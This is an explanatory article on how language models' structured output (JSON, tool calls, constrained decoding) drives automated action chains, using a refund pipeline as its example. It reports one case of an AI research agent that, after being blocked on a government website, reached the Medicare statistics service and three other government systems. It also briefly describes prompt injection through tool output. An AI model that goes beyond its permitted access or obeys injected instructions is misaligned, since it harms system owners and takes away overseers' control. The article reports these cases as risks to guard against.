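# Machine-Readable Output from Language Models and the Safety of Unsupervised Action Chains

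## How a model's text becomes an action

Structured output is text that a language model writes in a format another program can read, such as a filled-in record or computer code. A chatbot's advice in ordinary prose has no effect until a person reads it and acts on it, but a program can act immediately on a record in the expected format and pass the result to another program, or back to the model for another step. An action chain is a sequence in which each output triggers or feeds the next, and it is unsupervised if no person reviews the steps. This arrangement raises the questions of how far a dependable format makes language models fit for automated systems and what a company gives up when nobody checks the intermediate steps.

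A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In simplified terms, this is how a chatbot writes its whole reply, according to *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*, an autumn 2026 Live Science article on AI systems that exceeded their instructions. A text model has no separate way to act, so it can affect the outside world only through the tokens it produces.

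Other software can use that string only if it can break the string into parts. The usual format is JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), which writes a record as plain text, with names paired with values and braces around the whole. A parser is the part of a program that turns this text into separate values, and it rejects the text if even one bracket is missing. A schema is a formal description of the fields, types and permitted values that a JSON record must have. A receiving program is any software that parses a model's output and acts on it.

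Suppose an online shop gets an email: "The lamp from order 48213 arrived cracked. I paid 39.90 euros and would like my money back." The shop's program sends the email to a language model along with a schema of four fields, and the model returns this record:

```json
{
  "order_number": "48213",
  "reason": "damaged",
  "amount": 39.90,
  "action": "refund"
}
```

The schema requires a number for the amount and limits the reason to "damaged", "lost", "late" or "other", and the action to "refund", "replace" or "refer to staff". The receiving program parses the record and finds "refund" in the last field. It then orders the payment service to return 39.90 euros, writes a line in the shop's ledger, and sends the customer a reply, all without an employee having read the email. The shop is invented, but this use is common. In Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* (December 2024), Erik Schluntz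 and Barry Zhang list refunds among the actions that customer-support systems can carry out in code. A refund for a lost order is also one of the first examples in *Function calling*, OpenAI's current instructions for developers.

### One tool call, step by step

A tool call is a structured output that specifies a function for a program to run and the arguments to run it with. The function is a named piece of the developer's own code, and the arguments are the values it needs. OpenAI divides the exchange into five steps, which can be illustrated with the refund example.

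First, the shop's program sends the model a request containing the email and a list of available functions. Each entry gives a function's name, a plain-language description of what it does and when to use it, and a schema for its arguments. OpenAI's servers insert these entries into the text the model reads, in a syntax the company used in training, so a long list takes up space and costs money like any other input.

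The model then replies, either in ordinary prose or with one or more tool calls. In the shop's case the reply might contain this:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_01",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": "{\"order_number\": \"48213\", \"amount\": 39.90, \"reason\": \"damaged\"}"
}
```

The output no longer has an action field, because the function name now identifies the action. The arguments are JSON nested inside the outer JSON, and the program has to parse them separately.

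In the third step, the shop's program looks up the name, finds its own refund code and runs it with those arguments. The model has already finished its reply and has no part in this step. If the program discarded the reply, no money would move. OpenAI tells developers that "you must execute it and return the result." Prakash (2025) likewise writes in *Function calling using LLMs* that the model only creates a data structure describing the call. In Aalto University's *Tools, Agents, and Workflow Automation*, a course page for programmers, the application also inspects and validates the request before it runs anything. OpenAI's five steps include no such check between receiving the call and executing it, so a shop that wants to compare the refund amount with the price of the lamp has to write that check itself.

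Fourth, the program sends the model a new request containing the original email, the function descriptions, the tool call and its result, labelled with the call's identifier. The result can be JSON, an error code or a plain sentence such as "refund accepted". Fifth, the model writes either a closing message for the customer or another tool call, which the program handles in the same way.

The third step largely determines what the model's text can do. OpenAI's sample code passes the arguments to a JSON parser, which can only turn them into data. Prakash's sample code passes them to Python's `eval`, which runs whatever expression it receives, although the same article warns against using `eval` to invoke functions and recommends a fixed list of permitted ones. Both versions do the same thing with an ordinary argument, but if the argument were program code instead, the parser would report an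 error and `eval` would run the code.

### Whether a system that only writes text can act

A language model only produces text, but that text can cause harm when another program acts on it. A written payment order is also only text, and the bank moves the money because it has undertaken to act on such text. In the shop, a few dozen tokens determine whether money leaves the account, how much, and for which order. The receiving program executes the refund, so the model acts only in the sense that it determines what happens, within the range that program allows.

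Developers can make that range narrower or wider. OpenAI advises them not to have the model fill in values the program already has. If a customer has picked the order from a menu, for example, the function `submit_refund` should have no arguments, and the developer's code should supply the order number. The model then determines only whether a refund is issued. The shop in the example cannot remove every argument, because the model has to extract the order number from the email.

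A case from June 2026 shows how wide the range of actions can be. Live Science reported that an OpenAI system researching public spending on healthcare was blocked on an Australian government website, but still got into the Medicare statistics service and gained access to three other government systems. The Medicare service held aggregate statistics and no individual claims. These actions happened because other software ran what the model wrote.

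*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes a model's tendency to misbehave from the harm it can do directly. The tendency comes from the model, while the direct harm depends on the tools it can use. A system whose tools only analyse data can deceive its users but cannot itself delete a database. By the same reasoning, a shop's model that can only look up orders cannot issue a refund, though it could still mislead an employee into issuing one. The people who connect a model to its tools therefore decide most of what its text can do.

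### Fixed pipelines and agents

The shop's first version calls the model once. The code then issues a refund, makes a ledger entry and sends a reply, following steps and an order that the programmer fixed in advance. The model cannot add or skip a step. Anthropic calls such a system, in which models and tools run through "predefined code paths", a workflow; it is also called a fixed pipeline. If the model misreads the email, the shop may pay a wrong refund, but the system will not take a fourth action.

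An agent consists of a model and a harness working in a loop towards a goal. The model chooses each step, and the harness, which is the receiving program, executes the tool calls and returns the results. An agent for the same shop might be instructed to resolve the complaint and given functions for looking up orders, reading the returns policy, issuing refunds and sending emails. For the cracked lamp, the model could look up the order, find that the customer paid 34.90 and not 39.90, and refund the smaller sum. It could email the customer to request a photograph. It could also refund the lamp twice if the first refund returned an unclear error message. The programmer wrote none of these sequences. The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools or when the harness reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds.

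Anthropic advises using the simplest design that does the job. It says fixed paths are predictable on well-defined tasks, while agents suit problems where nobody can foresee the number of steps, though agents cost more and their errors can compound. Customer support can use either design. Schluntz and Zhang call it a natural fit for agents because conversations are open-ended, but they also use it to illustrate a workflow in which a model only sorts messages into general questions, refund requests and technical problems, and ordinary code sends each kind down its own path.

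That sorting design suggests that the difference is one of degree and depends on how many of the decisions the model makes. Prakash's example, a shopping assistant, falls in the middle. At each turn the model picks one of three functions (search, show a product, or ask the customer to clarify), the program runs it, and the customer speaks next. The list of tools doesn't determine how much the model decides. Stein notes that an agent's autonomy depends on how its developers configure it, so the same refund function can serve a pipeline that uses it once per email and an agent that uses it whenever the model selects it.

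### From hand-written rules to shared protocols

Before any of these interfaces existed, developers asked for a format in the prompt and wrote rules to extract the values from the reply. A rule that looked for the word "order" followed by digits would fail if the model wrote "your purchase, no. 48213". Asking for JSON helped only partly. Simon Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2024 live blog* (2024) records OpenAI's engineers recalling that models opened their replies with "Here is the JSON you asked for...", which no JSON parser accepts, and that developers begged for "Just the JSON please!" A failure like this at one step could break the whole application.

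OpenAI introduced function calling on 13 June 2023 in *Function calling and other API updates*, which presented two models further trained to detect when a request needed a function and to answer with JSON that fitted the function's description. The announcement's examples already covered most later uses of function calling. A request to email Anya about coffee became a call to `send_email`. A question about last month's orders became a database query, which the model wrote in full as the function's only argument. A Wikipedia article became a list of people with their birthdays.

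In the same announcement, OpenAI warned that a proof-of-concept attack had shown how "untrusted data from a tool's output can instruct the model to perform unintended actions", and called this an open research question. It advised developers to take in information only from trusted tools and to have the user confirm any action with real-world effects, such as sending an email or making a purchase. Willison, in *OpenAI*, a short comment on the announcement, observed that the company was describing prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in data) without using the name. Both pieces of advice are hard to apply to the refund pipeline. The shop cannot restrict the system to trusted text because its purpose is to read strangers' emails, and having an employee confirm every refund would remove much of the saving.

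The next two changes concerned the format. In November 2023, OpenAI's *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023) introduced JSON mode, which ensured valid JSON. The same release let a model request several functions in one message, as when a driver wants the window open and the air conditioning off. Valid JSON could still have the wrong fields or types. In August 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) introduced schema enforcement, which made the output match the developer's schema by blocking tokens that would violate it.

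Developers still had to connect each application to each service. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, from November 2024, proposed one open standard to replace the custom connectors for each data source. Under the protocol (MCP), the owner of a service runs a small program, called an MCP server, that offers tools in a common format to any application that connects. As Prakash explains, an application can now query a server at run time for its available tools, whereas the shopping assistant had three functions written into its code. That fixed list made the assistant easier to secure because it limited what the assistant could do.

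The standard spread quickly, reaching more than 10,000 active public servers by December 2025, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*. The same announcement said that Anthropic was transferring MCP to a new body it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. In July 2026 the protocol had its largest revision since launch. McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, described changes that let companies spread tool calls over many ordinary web servers and manage access centrally.

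### How widely companies use agents in 2026

AI agents are now common in large companies and less so elsewhere. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a global McKinsey survey in which 40% of respondents from organisations with more than a billion dollars in annual revenue said their organisation was scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. These figures are self-reported, and "scaling" may cover anything from a few coding assistants to an unstaffed refund desk.

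ChatGPT users' calls to MCP tools more than doubled in August 2026 alone, reaching 98 times their January level, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). The foundation, which oversees the protocol, gives no absolute number. OpenAI was also extending MCP support in ChatGPT at the time, so part of the rise reflects a new feature reaching existing users. In addition, a single request often produces several calls. Preparing for a meeting, for example, may involve a calendar, two sets of messages and a folder of documents.

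The best evidence on what the tools do comes from Stein, who collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers and sorted them into those that read data, those that analyse it, and "action tools", which change something outside the model, such as a file or an account balance. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools' share of usage rose from 27% to 65%. Software development accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. Most action tools serve tasks with moderate stakes, such as editing files, though tools for financial transactions are growing fast.

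"Usage" in that study means downloads, which Stein could match to about a fifth of the servers. A download shows that someone installed a server, but not whether a model ever called it, so the figures may reflect what developers try out more than what runs every day in production. They also don't show how often a person looks at a call before it runs. On that point, Stein cites an earlier survey of practitioners, in which 68% of those deploying agents typically allowed them no more than ten steps before a person stepped in.

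## Forcing output into a valid format

Each of those steps works only if the receiving program can parse the model's output. Training and careful prompts make broken records rarer, but software that picks tokens by probability will sometimes pick one that breaks the required format. Constrained decoding, the technique behind OpenAI's schema enforcement, prevents this by blocking all such tokens before each pick, without changing the model itself.

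### Blocking invalid tokens

The software first compiles the schema into rules that it can check quickly while the model writes. Each time the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, the checker works out which of them would still leave some way to finish a valid record. The software sets the probability of all the others to zero, divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one, and picks a token as usual.

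In symbols, let h be the prompt and the output so far, p(t | h) the model's probability for token t, and V(h) the set of valid next tokens. The constrained probability q is then

q(t | h) = p(t | h) / Z(h) for every token t in V(h), and 0 for every other token,

where Z(h) is the sum of p(t | h) over all tokens in V(h). Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call this sum the feasible mass. It is the share of its probability that the model had already placed on valid tokens. If Z is close to 1, the mask changes almost nothing. If Z is 0.01, the mask throws away 99% of what the model proposed.

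A cut-down version of the refund schema, with a single field, shows the loop at work:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "action": { "enum": ["refund", "replace", "refer to staff"] }
  },
  "required": ["action"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The exact tokens depend on the model's vocabulary, but a typical run looks like this:

| Output so far | Tokens that can come next |
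|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{"`, or `{` alone |
| `{"` | `action`, or a shorter piece such as `act` |
| `{"action` | `":`, or `"` alone |
| `{"action": "` | `ref`, `rep`, or a shorter piece such as `re` |
| `{"action": "ref` | `und`, `er`, or a shorter piece such as `u` |
| `{"action": "refund` | `"}`, or `"` alone |
| `{"action": "refund"}` | the marker that ends the output |

Suppose that at the first step the model gives "Here" a probability of 70%, "Sure" 20%, `{"` 8% and `{` 2%. Only the last two can begin a valid record, so Z is 0.1, and dividing by it raises their probabilities to 80% and 20%. The output can no longer open with the friendly preamble that used to break parsers.

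In most rows of the table, the format determines the text, and the model chooses only the value. Some constrained-decoding software, such as the open-source framework Guidance, inserts the predetermined text without running the model. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) measured a median of 6.4 milliseconds per token with Guidance on schemas for function calls, compared with 15.4 for the same model without constraints.

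### Why nested records need a grammar

For the one-field schema, the checker can be a finite-state machine, which is a fixed list of states, each with a rule for which characters may follow and which state they lead to. After `{"action": "ref`, the machine is in a state that allows only "u" or "e". Outlines, another open-source framework, compiles schemas into such machines.

A checker with a fixed list of states cannot count an unlimited number of open brackets. For example, the shop might let a complaint record contain a list of earlier complaints, each in the same format and with its own list. When the innermost record closes, the checker needs a count of the outer records still open, which could be any number. A programmer could copy the states for each level of nesting, but the checker would grow with every level and fail on records nested deeper than the last level copied.

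A context-free grammar solves the problem with rules that can refer to themselves. One rule might define a complaint as an opening brace, an action, a list of complaints and a closing brace. The checker for such a grammar is a pushdown automaton, a finite-state machine with a stack. It adds a marker to the stack when a record or list opens and removes a marker when it closes, and the output is complete only when the stack is empty. OpenAI chose grammars for this reason, giving the example of a web page description in which every element can contain further elements.

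The check has to be fast because it runs once per token. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* that recent open models have vocabularies of 128,000 to 262,000 tokens. A simple checker would try every token at each step. Tokens also don't always match the units of the grammar. For example, the single token `"}` ends both a piece of text and a whole record. Li and colleagues work out in advance what the parser's stack must look like for each token to be valid, so their software inspects the stack only once per step. For JSON schemas, it computes masks up to 30 times faster than earlier methods, and for programming languages, up to 700 times faster.

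Constrained decoding already adds little time for ordinary records. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) timed two frameworks on 14 tasks. XGrammar, which uses grammars, compiled a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed most models by less than 4%. Outlines took 2 to 5 seconds per schema on average and almost 20 seconds for the most complex one.

### What the guarantee covers

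The best-known figures come from OpenAI's launch of schema enforcement in August 2024. On the company's own test of complicated schemas, a model from 2023 matched the schema less than 40% of the time. Training a newer model on such schemas raised the figure to 93%, and adding constrained decoding raised it to 100%. The models are long out of date, but the gain from 93% to 100% shows why developers wanted constrained decoding. At 93%, a shop that receives a thousand emails a day would have about 70 unusable records daily.

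OpenAI listed exceptions at launch. A model could still refuse a request for safety reasons and return a separate refusal message instead of a record. Output could be cut off at the length limit. Enforcement did not work when the model requested several functions at once. OpenAI also supported only part of JSON Schema; for example, every field had to be required. Willison also quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who said a confused model can keep writing technically valid output without ever closing the record until it reaches the limit, and the developer pays for all of it. A program that issues refunds therefore has to check why the output ended before it uses the record, and send refusals and incomplete replies elsewhere, such as to an employee.

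Other providers have followed, including Anthropic, which added structured outputs to its developer platform in late 2025. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, April 2026) used the structured-output services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in a comparison. Only OpenAI's could enforce formats other than JSON. The exceptions above date from 2024, and supported features differ between providers, so developers have to check their schema against the current documentation.

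Geng and colleagues showed how much the supported features matter by collecting 9,558 schemas, most of them from real software projects, and running them through six systems. They counted how many schemas each system accepted and how often the output complied with those schemas. The table shows the results for schemas that describe function calls and for a hard set with 100 to 500 fields each.

| System | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: complied | Hard set: accepted | Hard set: complied |
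|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without constraints | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 98% | 60% | 69% |
| Llamacpp | 98% | 97% | 61% | 63% |
| Outlines | 99% | 96% | 47% | 6% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 100% | 9% | 100% |

OpenAI's service rejected most of the hard schemas, but its output complied with every schema it accepted. Google's Gemini did the same, accepting less than 1% of the hard set. The open-source frameworks accepted far more schemas and failed more often, partly because Geng and colleagues counted any schema that took longer than 40 seconds as a failure. The open-source frameworks also ran on a very small model, so their results are not directly comparable with OpenAI's. All of these programs have changed since January 2025.

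That study found that a framework can accept a schema but silently fail to enforce part of it, which matters especially when nobody reads the output. In a separate test of 45 groups of schema features, XGrammar let through invalid records in 38 groups, and Guidance in one. If the shop's schema set a maximum refund of 200 euros and the framework did not enforce that limit, a refund of 3,990 euros would pass as valid output. The receiving program can easily catch such errors by validating each record against the schema again before it acts.

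The guarantee holds up well for short, simple schemas. Chavan tested five models small enough to run on consumer hardware. Without constraints, four of them matched the schema in 79% to 93% of tasks. With either framework, all five reached 100%, although some valid records still held wrong values.

### How masking can change the content

The mask checks whether a token can still lead to a valid record but ignores how likely the model is to produce one after that token. This can change the model's answer.

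Suppose two tokens can begin a value. The model gives token A a probability of 0.9, but only 1% of what it would write after A is valid. It gives token B a probability of 0.1, and 90% of what it would write after B is valid. Both tokens pass the mask, so masking step by step picks A 90% of the time. If the model instead wrote freely and only the valid outputs were kept, A would begin about 9% of them. A leads to a valid output with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and B with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so A's share is 0.009 / 0.099.

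In the shop, A could be `ref` and B could be `rep`. A customer wants money back for a lamp bought six years ago, and the model's most probable answer is "refuse", which is not on the schema's list. The model begins with `ref`. The mask then blocks `use`, leaving only "refund" and "refer to staff". If "refund" is the more likely of the two, the shop pays, even though the model gave that answer a probability below 1%. Adding "refuse" to the list would prevent this particular error.

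*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a purer case. Its format allows five-digit strings of zeros and ones, but a string that starts with 0 must be 00000. That leaves 17 valid strings, and a model with no preference among them should produce each with probability 1/17. With masking, it produces 00000 half the time, because half of all runs begin with 0 and can then continue only one way.

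The correction is to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the unconstrained model would go on to finish a valid output, but computing that chance exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations. Developers can instead generate whole outputs and discard the invalid ones. This gives the right distribution, but it would discard nine outputs out of ten in the example with A and B. A more sophisticated sampling method from 2024, called ASAp, can need thousands of samples before it starts to approach the right distribution, according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025).

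Özgü and colleagues instead estimate the chance that the output will be valid. They let the model write 1,000 outputs without constraints, record which ones are valid, and train a small program to predict validity from the checker's current state and the next token. On average, this brought the output four to five times closer to the correct distribution than plain masking did, by a standard statistical measure of distance, and it took at most 25% longer. They tested the method on logical formulas and database queries, so its benefit for short JSON records is still unknown.

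For such records the distortion may often be slight. Reddy and colleagues show that each step adds a distortion of log(1/Z), which is zero when the model would have written a valid token anyway. It is large when the model would probably have written something else, such as an explanation in prose or an answer the schema doesn't allow.

### Whether a required format harms reasoning

The wider dispute, over problems that take several steps to solve, began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tested models on the same tasks in plain text and under increasingly strict format rules. Accuracy on reasoning tasks fell as the rules became stricter. On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76% in plain text, 75% when asked for JSON of any kind, and 49% when the prompt also prescribed the fields. But when a model had to pick a diagnosis or a category from a list,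 JSON often did no harm and sometimes helped, probably because it ruled out answers that were not on the list.

In that study, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field every time on a task that required joining the last letters of several words. Because a model writes from left to right, it produced the answer before any reasoning.

In a post on the blog of dottxt, which makes constrained-decoding software, Will Kurt replied that the losses came from poor prompts and badly designed schemas. Geng and colleagues then repeated three of the reasoning tasks with Kurt's prompts and a schema that put the reasoning first. All four open-source frameworks matched or beat unconstrained output on every task. The best raised accuracy on the mathematics problems from 80.1% to 83.8%.

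Researchers in 2026 tried to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it, and at first sight their results conflict. Lee and colleagues tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on mathematics, science and logic puzzles. Asking for a format lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered them by a further 1.6. Reddy and colleagues found that enforcement had the larger effect on 500 competition mathematics problems. Describing the schema in the prompt lowered scores by at most 5.2 points, while enforcing it lowered them by another 9 to 28.

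Enforcing the schema in Reddy and colleagues' test most likely also stopped the model from writing out its reasoning. The example schema in their paper has a single field, for the answer. A model that is only asked to use such a schema can ignore the request, reason in prose and still get credit for a correct answer. When software enforces the schema, the model can write only the answer. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports a similar effect in a commercial product. On hard mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini scored 10% when forced to reply with a function call, compared with about 60% when it could reason freely first. In JSON mode, which left room for reasoning, the loss was 9 points and not statistically significant.

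*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, October 2026) is the most careful comparison so far of masked and unconstrained output. It includes a short proof that masking cannot lower accuracy if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the correct answer fits the format. Masking divides the probability of each valid output by the product of the Z values along its path, where Z is the total probability of the valid tokens at each step. Every Z is at most 1, so the probability of the correct output cannot fall. In experiments with matched prompts and formats, on models with up to 27 billion parameters, masking consistently equalled or beat unconstrained output.

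The proof is compatible with the distortion described above. In the refund example, suppose "replace" was the right answer. Masking raises its probability from 9% to 10%, so accuracy has not fallen. But masking also raises the probability of "refund", a wrong answer, from under 1% to as much as 90%, and each of those refunds reaches the payment service. Without the mask, most of the outputs would have failed to parse, and the shop would have noticed.

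The condition that the correct answer must fit the format is also strict, because the proof treats the answer as one exact sequence of tokens. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, asked a model with 1.5 billion parameters to turn 200 requests into calendar entries. With instructions alone, every entry was valid and 91.5% were correct. With the schema enforced, every entry was still valid but only 48% were correct, and nearly all the errors were in the length of the meeting. The proof rules out such a drop if everything else is equal, so something else must have differed between the two runs, perhaps the spacing or the order of fields that the software allowed. Those differences change the token sequence even though a parser ignores them.

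In Ray's larger test, enforcing an answer-only schema across three small models lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. But many of the correct answers produced without enforcement were in records that no program could parse. The share of answers that were both correct and usable fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%.

Model quality also makes a large difference. Lee and colleagues found that asking for a format caused almost no loss in performance, and some gains, in three recent commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano). When the format was enforced, all three still did about as well or better in JSON overall, but GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on mathematics when OpenAI's software forced it to write XML, an older data format. These were the providers' smaller models, and stronger ones have come out since. The evidence suggests that a current commercial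 model loses almost no performance when writing JSON if it has room to reason first.

### Reasoning first, and naming the fields

The simplest remedy is to put a field for the reasoning before the field for the answer, as OpenAI suggested in 2024. In the refund pipeline, this matters more for deciding whether a cracked lamp qualifies for a refund under the returns policy than for copying an order number out of an email, which requires no reasoning. The schema should therefore put the reasons for a refund decision before the action.

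A more thorough remedy is to let the model write freely and impose the format afterwards. Lee and colleagues did this by asking for the answer in one request and reformatting it in a second. Asking the open model Qwen3-32B for LaTeX, a typesetting language, lowered the rated quality of its writing by 6.8 points, but having it write a draft first reduced the loss to 0.5 points. Models that produce hidden reasoning before their visible reply can get a similar benefit from a single request.

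Reddy and colleagues call their version draft-conditioned constrained decoding. The model first writes an unconstrained draft. The software then adds the draft to the prompt and has the model write the final record under the mask. With the solution already in the prompt, the model assigns much higher probability to the record's tokens, so Z rises and the mask has less to override. On school mathematics problems, a model with one billion parameters improved from 15.2% to 39.0%, and one with 14 billion from 86.4% to 95.2%. These gains are measured against plain constrained decoding, so they probably include the benefit of letting the model reason before it answers.

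A second pass takes time and money, and it can introduce errors. Tam and colleagues saw Llama 3 8B occasionally spoil a correct answer while converting it. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a one-pass method in which the model reasons freely until it writes a particular trigger token, after which the software applies the mask. This adds only 5 to 20 tokens, but if the model writes the trigger too early, the mask cuts its reasoning short.

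The names of the fields can affect the answer, because the model reads each name before it writes the value, so a name can work as an instruction. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, changed only the name of the reasoning field, from "steps" to a full sentence telling the model to solve the problem step by step. On school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 81.3% to 89.1%, while Llama-3.2-3B fell from 60.5% to 48.5%. When the prompt also contained that sentence, the Llama model reached 68.5%, its best result. The effects were weaker and mostly inconclusive on harder problems, and Le tested only open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Still, a programmer who renames a field to tidy the code may change which refunds the model approves, and should rerun the tests, as after any change to the prompt.

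## Valid records with wrong values

Rerunning the tests helps only if they compare the model's values with the correct ones. Almost any version of the pipeline would pass a test that only checks records against the schema, because a record can satisfy its schema and still contain wrong values.

A record is structurally correct if it parses and matches its schema, and semantically correct if its values are true to the source and fit the task. The refund schema requires a number for the amount and text for the order number, so it accepts 93.90 in place of 39.90 and "48231" in place of "48213". Whether the values are right depends on the email, the order and the shop's returns policy, none of which the schema contains.

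Constrained decoding guarantees only a record's structure, and validating the record against the schema again afterwards doesn't show whether its values are correct. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2026) measured structure and correctness separately on five business tasks, including invoice extraction and questions about company policy. It compared six ways of connecting a model to a Python program. Three produced almost only valid records, with average quality scores of 0.91 to 0.94 out of 1. Across the whole test, automatic scoring flagged many valid records as probably wrong, especially in extraction and policy questions.

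### Why a wrong value is harder to notice than a broken record

When a record fails to parse, the program stops or asks the model again, but a valid record with a wrong value passes to the next step. In Ray's calendar test, one request was for a 30-minute meeting with Leo. The model returned a valid entry with the right date, time, attendee and topic but a length of 180 minutes, which a calendar would have accepted. Automatic retries work well for invalid JSON, but an error like this doesn't trigger them.

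Hand-written extraction rules are brittle, but their failures tend to be easy to notice. *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026) compares such rules with language models on the records of satellite tests. The rules scored a perfect 1.0 on the text they were designed for, but only 0.126 when the layout changed. They failed by returning nothing, while the models' errors were plausible values. A shop's staff would soon notice if refunds stopped, but they might not notice for months that some refunds were a few euros too high.

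Software further along the chain may accept the wrong value too. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) sent four versions of one query to a commercial data service that filters by job level and company size, and the service reported success each time. The correct version returned 28,417 results. Writing "vice_president" instead of "vp" returned none. Writing the size range with a hyphen instead of a comma returned 160,884, the same number as leaving out the size filter.

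An agent reads such results before its next step, so it has a chance to catch the error. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) introduced faults into the tools of six models and recorded whether the models treated the result as a problem. They did so in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60%. Even the 58.8% overstates how well they detected errors, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which nothing was wrong. Instructing two of the models to check each result made no measurable difference. All six models are older than the current ones, which may do better.

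### How often the values are wrong

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (April 2026) report the broadest measurement in *The Structured Output Benchmark*. They gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared each record with an answer prepared by people and cross-checked by another model. The benchmark has 5,000 cases based on Wikipedia passages, 209 on images of document pages and 115 on audio recordings of meetings. The models received the images and recordings as accurate transcripts, so the scores exclude errors in reading scans or recognising speech.

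The main measure, value accuracy, is the share of values in the correct record that the model reproduces exactly and in the right place:

value accuracy = number of exactly matching values / number of values in the correct record

Suppose the correct record gives a film director's name as "Hal Ashby", the nationality as "American" and the field `is_alive` as false. A model that writes "United States" for the nationality matches two of the three values and scores 0.667, although its record is valid. A record that breaks the schema scores zero.

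The table shows the model that scored highest on value accuracy for each kind of source. The word-overlap column gives partial credit for values that share some words with the correct answer. All scores are averages weighted toward complicated schemas.

| Source | Average length in tokens | Best model | Matched the schema | Word overlap | Value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 919 | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 88.4% | 83.0% |
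| Images | 527 | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% | 83.7% | 67.2% |
| Audio | 7,373 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 46.4% | 23.7% |

The length of the meeting transcripts probably explains part of the low score on audio. Length can't explain the drop from text to images, because the image transcripts were the shortest, but they also had more complicated schemas.

GPT-5.4 had the highest overall score in the benchmark. Its output matched the schema in 99.3% of cases, but only 46.9% of its records had every value correct. Both figures are weighted by schema complexity, and the second excludes the audio cases.

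Some of that gap comes from the scoring. Exact matching counted "First of December" as wrong where the answer was "December 1st", and a book number as wrong because it lacked the prefix "ISBN:". A list with the right items in a different order also lost marks. One of the published example schemas requires a free-text explanation, which a model could hardly reproduce word for word. The best audio model's word-overlap score is almost twice its value accuracy, so wording accounts for much of its shortfall. Other errors were real, as when a model wrote "25 to 35" for a meeting in which the target market was people aged 15 to 35.

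Singh and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning wherever the provider allowed it, because companies often run extraction that way. Reasoning might have raised some scores. The researchers work for JigsawStack, whose own model, Interfaze-Beta, came sixth overall. Stronger models have since replaced most of those in the table. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that valid records can contain wrong values, but weaker evidence of how often current models produce them.

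### Which errors schema enforcement repairs

In a side test on the audio cases, Singh and colleagues turned on the providers' schema enforcement for three models. Value accuracy changed by -0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

In Chavan's September 2026 test of small models, enforcement made every record valid and also fully corrected one kind of wrong content. On a task about a shop receipt, two models had written the prices as text, such as `"4.98"` or `"$4.98"`, where the schema required numbers. Enforcement restricted the prices to digits and a decimal point, and the two models' accuracy on that task rose from zero to 100%.

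Another task required two tool calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrote only the search call, with and without enforcement. The output was valid because the schema required at least one call. Requiring two would have forced the model to add another call here, but the right number depends on the request, and a programmer can't set it in advance for every email a shop receives.

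A model with one billion parameters did write both calls under enforcement, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.", an empty numbered list. The output still got full marks because Chavan's score for tool calls checked only whether the required arguments were present, not what they contained. A shop that monitored its pipeline the same way would record empty replies to customers as successes.

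This was a small test with hand-made tasks, and larger models are less likely to omit an email, but enforcement has the same limit for a model of any size. Blocking tokens can turn a price written as text into a number because the correct number is among the permitted outputs and the model already favours it. It can't make a model send an email that the model would otherwise omit.

### Longer documents and newer models

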